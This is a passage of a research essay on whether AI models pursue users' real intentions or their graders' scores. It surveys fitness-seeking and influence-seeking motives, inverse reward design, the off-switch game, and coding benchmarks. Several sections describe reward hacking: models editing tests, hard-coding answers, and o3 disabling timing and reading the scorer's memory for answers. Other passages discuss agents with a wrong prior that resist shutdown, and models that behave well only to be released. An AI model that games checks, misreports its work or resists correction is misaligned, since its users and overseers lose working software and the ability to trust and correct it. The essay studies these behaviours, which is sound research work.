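But "do what the user wants" is also a strategy that works in many environments. Variety can explain why a broad strategy displaces narrow tricks, but not why that strategy would be to serve the grader. As Christiano and Finnveden argued in reply to Turner, there must also be tasks where serving the grader gets more reward than serving the user. A coding task whose tests accept a faulty program is one example. Fixing the tests would remove the advantage, but not necessarily the reward-seeking it had already produced. A model that correctly predicts what the fixed tests reward would score as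 well as one that serves the user, so training would no longer favor one over the other.

### Models that seek to be selected

A model that acts for the grader may not value reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward in the middle of a causal chain. An action earns reward, the reward causes training to strengthen whatever produced the action, and whatever was strengthened influences how the released model behaves. A motive aimed at any link in this chain can survive training. Fitness-seekers are models that aim to be selected or aim for something that leads closely to selection, and reward-seekers are one of several types.

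Another type seeks only the return on its current action. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without a discount, the return $G_t$ is then the same at every step, so this type behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. The two types can behave differently when the training algorithm limits the updates for individual actions. A third type, the *influence-seeker*, aims to shape what the model does after release, and will give up reward if that helps it to be selected.

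Redwood Research argues that all these motives are plausible for the same reasons as reward-seeking. Each is a single aim that applies in every training environment and needs no further plan. A *schemer*, by contrast, seeks selection only as a means to some long-term goal. It has to keep checking whether seeking selection still serves that goal, and this extra reasoning might weaken if training never requires it. Models could also do equally well in training with a mix of narrower motives.

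Developers could tell some of these types apart by truthfully offering a model full control over its own training inside an isolated computer. In theory, a model that wants reward now would set its reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker would behave well to be released. But either might suspect a trick. Redwood Research also warns that training against visible reward-seeking could leave developers with influence-seekers, which are harder to spot.

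Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't separate these motives, and they say explicitly that their definition covers both models that value reward for itself and models that want it for some other purpose. In the promise test, the late checkpoint sided with the grader over OpenAI's leadership, which may count slightly against influence-seeking. The leadership presumably affects which models the company releases more than a test suite does, so an influence-seeker that understood this would have had a reason to side with the leadership, unless it thought that only its score would decide whether it survived.

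The patchwork explanation fits some of the misbehaviour of current models. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, models write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems. The essay calls this misbehaviour "somewhat incoherent", though increasingly like fitness-seeking. A patchwork of old tricks explains the late o3 checkpoint less well, because that checkpoint changed its quotation marks to suit a preference the researchers invented.

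### What kind of goal this is

Any model trained on a grader's score has a goal in the weakest of the four senses, whatever it has learned to pursue. The contrastive experiments add evidence of a goal in the second sense. The hypothesis that the model does what it believes the grader rewards predicted that the late checkpoint would keep its promise under one belief and break it under the other. It also predicted the checkpoint's coding style, but it is less dependable for longer programming tasks.

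The evidence for a goal inside the model is incomplete. Changing the late checkpoint's belief about the grader changed its behaviour, so the belief was a cause, but the researchers did not locate the belief or the motive in the network. The steering result for Claude Fable 5 comes closer, because researchers edited a representation and observed the effect.

The late o3 checkpoint also comes closer to having a goal of its own than the other language models described so far. It followed the grader in several kinds of task, even when its instructions did not mention one. It did so against its developer's known wishes and, in the odd-number case, against the user's request. But the researchers treat reward-seeking as something that may vary between settings, and they have not shown that the goal persists in the released o3.

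The goal of scoring well is unusual because what it requires depends on someone else's standards, much as an employee who wants a good appraisal will be punctual under one manager and sociable under another. Often, nobody grades the response to a user's private request. Redwood Research thinks a reward-seeker may then act as though it were still in training, in which case the quality of its work would depend on its guess about how an imaginary grader would score it.

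## An agent that treats its written reward as a clue

A model that works for its grader treats the score as its goal. An agent could instead treat the score as evidence of what its writer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how such an agent could reason. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She writes a reward that works well for grass and dirt, the only terrain she has in mind. When the robot later encounters lava, her reward gives it no reason to go around.

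Suppose that each step subtracts 1 from the reward, that a 4-step route to the target crosses one lava cell, and that an 8-step route avoids it. An agent that reads the reward literally takes the lava route, which scores −4 rather than −8. An agent that reads the reward as evidence knows no more about lava, but it considers that Alice had no occasion to mention lava, so it doesn't infer from her silence that lava is harmless. If it gives equal odds to lava subtracting 0 or 10, the lava route is worth −4 − 5 = −9 on average, so the agent takes the 8-step route.

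### From the written reward to the true one

In this method, a reward adds up the features of a route, such as its steps and lava cells, after multiplying each by a weight. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w$ a set of weights she might have meant, and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind. The probability that she meant $w$ is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

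Here $\tilde\phi$ holds the average features of the routes the robot takes in $\tilde M$ when it follows the written reward, so $w^\top \tilde\phi$ is how good those routes are if $w$ is what Alice meant. $\beta$ represents how good the agent assumes she is at writing rewards, and when it is 0 the agent learns nothing from her reward. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so that a candidate $w$ doesn't get a high probability merely because all behaviour scores highly under it. $P(w)$ is the *prior*, the probability the agent gave to $w$ before it saw her reward.

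In the lava example, suppose that Alice could have written only two rewards, one that ignores lava and one that subtracts 10 for it, and that $\beta$ is 1. If her training ground has no lava, both rewards produce the same route, so her choice between them gives no evidence about whether lava is harmful. Now suppose the training ground contains the two routes above. If lava is harmless, the reward that ignores it leads to a route worth −4 and the other leads to one worth −8, so she would write the first with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-8})$, or about 0.98. If lava lowers a route's value by 10, the values are −14 and −8, and she would write the first with probability of about 0.0025.

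| Alice's training ground | Chance she ignores lava if it is harmless | Chance she ignores lava if it costs 10 | Agent's probability that lava costs 10 | Agent's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | 50% | 50% | 50% | Detour |
| Both routes, with lava | 98% | 0.25% | 0.25% | Through the lava |

The same written reward thus leads to opposite behaviour, depending on what its author had seen.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava afterwards, and counted the runs in which an agent entered lava. Their agent reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each type of ground. The result was essentially the same in a harder version, where the agent saw each cell only as 50 numbers, none of which stood for lava, and the researchers fitted the written reward to samples of grass, dirt and target cells. All methods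 did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

Another version resembles CoinRun, where the coin and the wall always appeared together. Two sensors gave the same reading for every cell in training, but later some cells registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The agent treated the two sensors as equally likely to determine the reward, and went to the cell that registered as a target on both.

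These results also depend on how the agent handles its uncertainty. Averaging was enough in the example with two routes, but if the agent were as likely to earn 10 from lava as to lose 10, the average reward would be 0 and an averaging agent would walk through it. The researchers had the agent sample many candidate rewards and choose the route with the best worst case. Such an agent avoids anything unfamiliar, including, they admit, "a giant pot of gold". They expect the agent would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer questions. In the two-route example, a truthful answer about lava would let the agent take the short route half the time and the detour otherwise, raising its average reward from −8 to −6, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 2.

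### Reading a request in context

The same reasoning applies to instructions in language. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a "lossy projection" of the user's intent, much as a written reward is an incomplete version of the true one. The prompt leaves out what the user took for granted and what the user had already rejected. Listeners routinely fill such gaps. When told that some of the apples are red, they infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their method as its counterpart for rewards.

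An *assistance game* makes this a problem for two players. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a prior over the possibilities. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is rewarded directly. Such a machine can represent an ultimate goal beyond its spec as probabilities over what the person might want.

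Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant for a puzzle in which a person tries to reach one of four gems behind locked doors. In simplified form, it computes

$$P(g \mid a, u) \propto P(g)\, P(a \mid g)\, P(u \mid g),$$

where $g$ is a goal, $a$ is what the person has done so far and $u$ is what the person said. The assistant works out plans for each gem and checks how well they explain the person's moves. A language model estimates how likely someone with a given plan would be to say those words. When the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, the assistant brings both. Over 30 problems, 97 per cent of the help it chose was correct, compared with 65 per cent for the better of two assistants that took requests literally and 83 per cent for human participants.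 *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) treats requests for flights in a similar way, as evidence of how much a user cares about price or carrier, so that an agent can choose well among flights the user has never discussed.

### Building an unknown house

The puzzle had only four possible goals, which the researchers had listed in advance. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect one. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because early guesses about the house are usually wrong.

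AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. Its network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search uses these predictions to compare possible actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of language-model training:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by simulated person | Built by assistant |
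|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict a builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they also needed significantly fewer block actions than when they built alone. If AssistanceZero made a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

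This is good evidence that a machine can pursue a goal nobody has told it, but the comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. The imitating assistant learned from only about nine recorded sessions with a human helper, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback. AssistanceZero also got its prior from houses in the same collection as the test houses, so it might have been much less helpful to a person who wanted a bridge.

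### When the prior or the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that an agent with a wrong prior can be confidently mistaken. If the agent in the lava example had assigned only a 10 per cent chance to a penalty of 10 for lava, it would have valued the short route at −5 and taken it. If it had assigned that possibility no chance, no evidence could have raised the probability above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

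The mistake can also remove the agent's reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off if it is unsure what the person wants and the person is somewhat rational. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 6 if the person stops the robot only when the plan is bad. But a robot that is wrongly certain the plan is good expects 10 either way, so it has nothing to gain by letting the person decide. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave examples in which a programmer's error in the reward model has this effect. People's mistakes make deferring even less attractive, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves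 that a robot will defer to an imperfectly rational person only if it is uncertain.

A wrong model of how people behave causes a similar problem, because the agent misinterprets what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in such a model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for the worst case. But it also provides the best counterargument, showing that under certain assumptions the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In its experiments, better models of people consistently improved the inferences.

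AssistanceZero's developers compared their models of people with real players. After five minutes, simulated players that always tried to maximise reward had finished at least 96 per cent of a house, while real players had finished 42 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 44 per cent, and assistants trained with it also worked better with other simulated players.

The reply shows that developers can reduce these errors, but it doesn't fully answer Carey, because an agent certain of a wrong prior won't notice that anything needs fixing. An agent can help guard against this by watching for behaviour that fits its model poorly. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot that loses confidence this way would typically choose not to act. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something simpler than a correct prior, such as one small component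 that engineers have verified.

### Whether human text supplies the prior

Nobody could write down a prior over everything a user might want, but a language model may have learned one in pretraining. In *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 already came close to providing a usable function for judging outcomes as people would. He distinguished this from understanding human values, because an AI that understood them might still lie or stay silent. His argument is convincing for lava, which any current model would identify as bad for robots. But an assistant also has to infer what a particular user wants from what that user has said and done, and a model could contain a great deal of knowledge about people in general without doing this well.

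Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, had language models propose possible goals and rank them. On 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing candidates in pairs found the right one every time if the model was given a list that included it. When the model had to generate the list itself, the same method succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, about as often as asking for an answer directly. The questions were not real requests, but the result suggests that thinking of the right goal may be harder than recognising it.

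*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a usable prior. Its program, REVOIR, has a language model suggest what a user might mean and score how well each suggestion fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the answer should improve the outcome enough to justify the burden of asking, as in the calculation about asking Alice. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences without learning from any example users. An agent that always asked did roughly as well but needed 11 times as many questions. With example users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask.

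Language models seem to use this knowledge poorly without such a program. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort improving their answers. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models that process images and text to ask when unsure which object a speaker meant, but the models often failed to recognise their own uncertainty. In early 2026, the best of 16 models passed only 48.3 per cent of the scenarios about unstated requirements in *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026).

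Training can improve the inference itself. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied a model with 9 billion parameters that recommended one of three flights after seeing a simulated user's earlier choices. Before fine-tuning, its recommendations matched an ideal reasoner's barely more often than chance. Fine-tuning on the user's true choices raised agreement to 69 per cent, and fine-tuning on the ideal reasoner's recommendations raised it to 84 per cent, even though those recommendations were sometimes wrong. They probably worked better as training data because they showed what the evidence supported at each point.

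Probes could detect beliefs about the user's preferences in the middle layers of both fine-tuned models. Transferring those beliefs from the better model to the other improved the other's recommendations, so the beliefs partly caused the recommendations. The poor result before fine-tuning is weak evidence of how much a model knows about typical travellers, because the simulated users could prefer either end of each scale, including high prices over low ones.

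One could test both the prior and the inference by keeping a request the same and changing what its author knew. Suppose a manager tells an agent to take the shortest route through a warehouse, and there is now a spill on that route. In one version the manager wrote the instruction before the spill, and in the other just after inspecting it. An agent that follows instructions literally will cross the spill both times, and one that has only learned that spills are bad will go around it both times. An agent that reads the instruction as evidence should go around in the first version and be much more willing to cross in the second, because the manager knew about the spill when writing the instruction. Alice's silence about lava was likewise stronger evidence when her training ground contained it.

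To find out whether a model had learned this from text alone, researchers would have to run the test on a base model as well as on later checkpoints, since the model might have learned it from human ratings in post-training instead. They could then look for the model's representation of what the manager knew, edit it, and see whether the agent changed its route.

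## Coding agents and what the user did not write down

Suppose a programmer sees that a calendar program is failing one of its tests, and tells a coding agent to "make the failing test pass". The program decides which years are leap years, and at present it counts every year divisible by 4. The test checks 1900, which was not a leap year, because a year ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. The agent can make the test pass in at least three ways:

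| What the agent does | Test for 1900 | Program's answer for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug by adding the rule about years ending in 00 | Passes | Right |
| Alters the test so that it expects a leap year | Passes | Wrong |
| Hard-codes the case: "if the year is 1900, answer no" | Passes | Wrong |

All three achieve the given goal, but only the real fix achieves the ultimate goal of a calendar with the right dates, which the programmer didn't think to mention. A rule against editing tests would not be enough, because tests can be wrong too. If the test had required 2000 not to be a leap year, the agent should have corrected the test.

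An agent might hard-code 1900 because it doesn't represent the ultimate goal and is only trying to pass the test. It might instead represent the ultimate goal but not act on it, perhaps because it tries to satisfy whatever scores it, or because a long record of other behaviour outweighs its instructions, as happened with the fund managers that drifted. Or it might lack the skill to find the right rule. The finished code doesn't show which of these happened, but the remedies differ. Explaining the calendar's purpose mainly helps an agent that didn't already know it.

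### Comparing the code with its purpose

In August 2025 the developers of the code editor Zed argued that language models cannot build software because they cannot make the comparison this request requires. A good engineer, they wrote, repeatedly forms an idea of what the program should do, writes some code, forms an idea of what the code does, and changes either the code or the requirements where the two ideas differ. Models can write code, run tests and fix a fault that somebody points out. But the developers said models cannot hold both ideas clearly enough to compare them, so when a test fails, a model can only guess whether to change the code or the test.

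The developers blamed this on models being bad at noticing what is missing from their context, giving too much weight to its most recent part, and inventing details. They accepted that models could finish a job in one go if it was simple and had clear requirements, and they hoped that these weaknesses could be overcome.

If they are right that hard-coding usually comes from a failure to represent the ultimate goal, we should expect models to overlook that goal when a request leaves out something essential or when a test contradicts the program's purpose. Researchers have tested both cases.

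### Requests with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same software tasks with and without the details, to separate failures caused by missing information from failures caused by missing skill. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, each with tests that check the repair. Human annotators had confirmed that these issues contained enough information to solve them. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each issue that left out many details, such as code snippets and error messages.

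Each model worked from the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version with a chance to ask questions. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user. It had the full issue and answered only from it, but could also say which files needed changing.

When the researchers required the models to ask questions, every model solved significantly more issues than it did with only the short version, by up to 74 per cent. The models had the skill to solve these extra issues but had lacked the information. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 did 89 per cent as well as it did with the full issue, while DeepSeek-V2 did 59 per cent as well and Llama 3.1 70B 54 per cent.

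The models almost never asked unless the prompt mentioned it. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave them either the full or the short issue, made questions optional and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged them:

| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked when nothing was missing | Failed to ask when details were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
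| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 100% |

Llama asked about nearly everything, so its questions are little evidence of whether it noticed a gap. Qwen 3 Coder never asked when it had a choice, though it was evidently able to find out what the user wanted. When the researchers made questions compulsory, it asked about six per issue and obtained more information than any other model.

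An agent does not always need to ask, because it can sometimes fill the gap itself. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about things it could not have found there. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes guessed missing details correctly from prior knowledge, which may partly come from issues in its training data. The shortened issues were vaguer than most that real users write, and real users would probably answer fewer questions than GPT-4o did.

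In software, tests and existing code often reveal part of what the user left out. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder situation, in which a simulated user planning a trip reveals preferences gradually and indirectly. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might only mention a packed schedule. The model can search for flights, hotels and restaurants and ask questions before recommending one option for each part of the trip.

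On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted 20 per cent of the time. Each part of a trip had three or four suitable options among about 18, so a random guess would be suitable roughly one time in five. GPT-4o's recommendations were suitable 36 per cent of the time. No model discovered more than 26 per cent of the preferences by asking, although the simulated user volunteered some others when a conversation stalled.

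When models could recommend several options for each part and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71. But the share of preferences that came out in its conversations fell from 27 to 15 per cent, so it improved by covering more possibilities rather than by understanding the user better. Longer conversations didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4 learned more of the users' preferences than any other model but scored slightly below GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so knowing what a user wants and choosing accordingly are partly separate abilities.

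These results partly support Zed's developers, since models often failed to look for missing information. They are weaker evidence that models cannot compare requirements with code, because the models used the answers well once they had them.

### When passing the tests means breaking the spec

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models tasks whose tests contradicted the written description. In one version, they changed one expected answer so that, for example, a function that should return 2 had to return 3 to pass. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so no consistent program could pass both. They told the models to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test seemed wrong, and not to modify the tests. The models could still edit the test files, and they had up to ten attempts.

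No program that follows the description can pass the tests, so every pass is a shortcut, and a lack of skill does not excuse it. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve several files, GPT-5 took a shortcut in 76 per cent of cases when one expected answer in the tests had been changed, and in 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one changed answer, it did so in only 2.9 per cent.

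The models used both bad solutions to the calendar request. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder took shortcuts on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, they altered the tests more than 79 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, and when only one expected answer had changed, they mostly hard-coded that case. They also wrote objects that compared as equal to anything and functions that returned a different answer on the second call.

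A model that adds an exception for one input has probably worked out that its general rule gives a different answer. There is better evidence that models noticed the conflict from a further experiment, in which the researchers let them end a task by flagging an error in it for a human. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate of shortcuts fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Both models' results on the ordinary tasks fell only slightly, so they were not flagging everything. These two models could therefore often tell that something was wrong with the tests, contrary to what Zed's developers claimed. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

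Some of the shortcuts have a more charitable explanation. A model that follows the changed test might be guessing that the description is out of date. In a real project, a test may be newer than the description and a better guide to what the maintainers want. In a 2026 discussion of coding benchmarks, OpenAI noted that problem descriptions, accepted code and tests do not always match, because people wrote them for one another during long discussions. But the prompt had told the model whether to follow the description or the test, and this explanation doesn't work for contradictory tests, which can't both reflect what the maintainers want. It may account for part of the difference between GPT-5's 76 and 54 per cent.

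#### What o3 said about its shortcuts

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives stronger evidence of a model that knew what the user wanted and did something else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software calculated the right answer, compared it with the program's output and measured the time taken. o3's program disabled the step that made the timing accurate, then searched the scoring software's memory for the right answer and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

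On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its shortcuts *did* match the user's intentions. It may have misunderstood those tasks or seen finding a loophole as part of the challenge. These answers make the ten "no"s more informative, because they show that o3 did not simply condemn whatever METR asked about. But METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan, and the question may have led o3 to consider the user's intention for the first time. The answers therefore show that o3 could recognise the intention, but not that it had it in mind while planning.

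METR asked o3 to speed up a program and tried adding instructions to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat, with 20 runs for each wording, but o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when told that the work would help scientists and have real consequences. Zhong and colleagues had more success in reducing shortcuts by changing the prompt. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 took shortcuts in 92 per cent of cases when told to implement the function and pass all tests, but in 1 per cent when told to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85 to 33 per cent.

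The successful prompt, like the option to flag a task, gave the model something else to do. METR's reminders ruled out the shortcut but offered no other way to finish with a high score. This may explain the different results, but the tasks also differed, so the explanation needs a direct test.

A task's set-up affects how often models take shortcuts. o3 took them in about 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of METR's tasks. Shortcuts were more than 43 times as common on METR's research-engineering tasks, where o3 could usually read the whole scoring program.

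Greater capability alone does not seem to solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues generally saw more shortcuts in more capable models, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. More recently, the British government's AI Security Institute found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating in one of its evaluations. Its researchers think the details of training matter more.

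### From passing tests to being accepted

A model can pass fair tests without cheating and still not deliver what its user wanted. Open-source projects are a good place to measure this because their maintainers decide whether to *merge* each proposed change into the official code.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models, without telling them who or what had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore scored each model relative to this human rate, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted scored 50 per cent.

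On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points lower than the models' score on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests. An earlier METR study compared tests with human review on only 18 tasks. Those tasks were much larger, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

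The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, faults the tests had missed. They rejected others for poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. As models get better at what the tests check, more of the remaining failures may therefore concern requirements that nobody wrote down.

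METR warns against concluding that the models could not have done better. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments, and better prompts might have fixed many of the problems. The comparison favored the models in one respect, because METR told the reviewers not to mind if a change lacked new tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

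#### What a maintainer looks for

The company Cognition built a benchmark around this kind of judgement. In June 2026, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, described how maintainers of 36 projects had turned their own standards into criteria for grading a change. Most of these criteria would apply to the calendar request even though it mentions none of them:

| What the maintainer checks | In the calendar program |
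|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | 2000 and 2100 also get the right answer |
| Nothing else breaks | Appointments already in the calendar keep their dates |
| New tests detect the original fault | A new test for 2100 fails on the old code |
| The change touches only what it must | The agent leaves the page layout alone |
| The code suits the project | The agent uses the project's date functions instead of writing its own |

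Some criteria concern future changes to the code. In one task, the agent had to create a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, for printing all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines in the old way. The user would see the same text either way, but if the maintainers later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The single function was presumably meant to make such changes easy, so the agent followed the words of the request but missed part of its purpose.

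Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning what an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. If a request describes a bug in one place and parallel code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. For example, a calendar might use the same faulty rule in two places to decide how many days February has.

The scores are much lower than on the benchmark's previous version:

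| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

In November 2026 Anthropic reported an average score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. A change scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise earns points for quality, up to 100 per cent. The average is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Fable 5.2 must have met the essential criteria in at least 49.1 per cent of its attempts, and in more if it lost any points for quality. For example, it would score about 49 per cent if it met them in 60 per cent of attempts and averaged 82 per cent on those.

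The scores also don't measure how many failures came from misjudging what the user wanted. Part of the drop is probably due to a lack of skill, because the new tasks need more code and their reference solutions change 67 per cent more files than before. Researchers could separate the two causes by borrowing the design of *Ambig-SWE* and running each task again with the maintainer's criteria in the prompt. Failures that disappeared would have come from what the request left out, and most of the others from a lack of skill.

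In Cognition's view, models have become very good at following long, careful specs but still struggle to infer intent and respect unstated constraints. That fits the low scores for unstated requirements in *Implicit Intelligence*. Zed's developers have moderated their position. One of them wrote in Zed's *We're Not Building AI Features for the Money* (2026) that it was "to a great extent" still true that models can't build software, and that relying too heavily on agents had produced code that seemed right but failed when the team built on it. But the same developer now writes less than half of the lines by hand, and finds that models write tests and spot unusual cases about as well as a person.

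### Instructions as evidence of intent

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, now addresses this gap. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the October 2026 revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models must go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive and understand people's intentions and values. Under the revised Spec, a model should serve what people value, and their instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. This idea is similar to the formula that treats a written reward as evidence of the true one.

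According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the Model Spec explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context, in addition to instructions, to understand what someone wants. When instructions conflict, a chain of command determines which ones apply. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both.

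On this approach, the words "make the failing test pass" are good evidence that the programmer wants the tests to pass, and the program being a calendar is good evidence that the dates should be right. An agent that hard-coded 1900 would ignore the second. But if the programmer had added "keep the old rule, because our archive depends on it", the agent should leave the rule alone, even though it gives the wrong answer for 1900. The added sentence is stronger evidence of this programmer's purpose than the agent's general knowledge of calendars.

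A harder case is when a test and the documentation disagree and nothing shows which is more recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the spec's new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict. His criticism matters here because the easy cases hardly need a theory of intent. Almost anyone would agree, for example, that an agent shouldn't delete a test to make it stop failing.

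The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and does not measure how they do behave. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Reuters report in which OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the update and it is exploring new training methods.

### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to write a fuller spec. Cognition gives an example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the prompt lists what the program must do, what it can leave out, how a hidden check will test it and how fast it has to run. Models do well with such prompts, but writing them takes time. For the first version of FrontierCode, maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total. Much of that time went into checking that the criteria accepted good solutions and rejected bad ones, so an ordinary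 request would need far less. But explaining a small repair completely can still take longer than making it. The author can also only include what comes to mind, and Alice did not think of lava.

Clarifying questions shift some of this work to the agent, which asks only about what it needs. They also interrupt the user, and how much that matters depends heavily on how often requests are incomplete. Suppose that 20 of every 100 requests lack something important. At the rates that Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured, Claude Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement would fail to ask a needed question in about 4 of those 20 and would interrupt the user needlessly about 2 times. Claude Sonnet 3.5 with moderate encouragement would miss only 2 but interrupt needlessly 19 times. Many users would prefer the first agent because it interrupts them less, even though it misses more incomplete requests.

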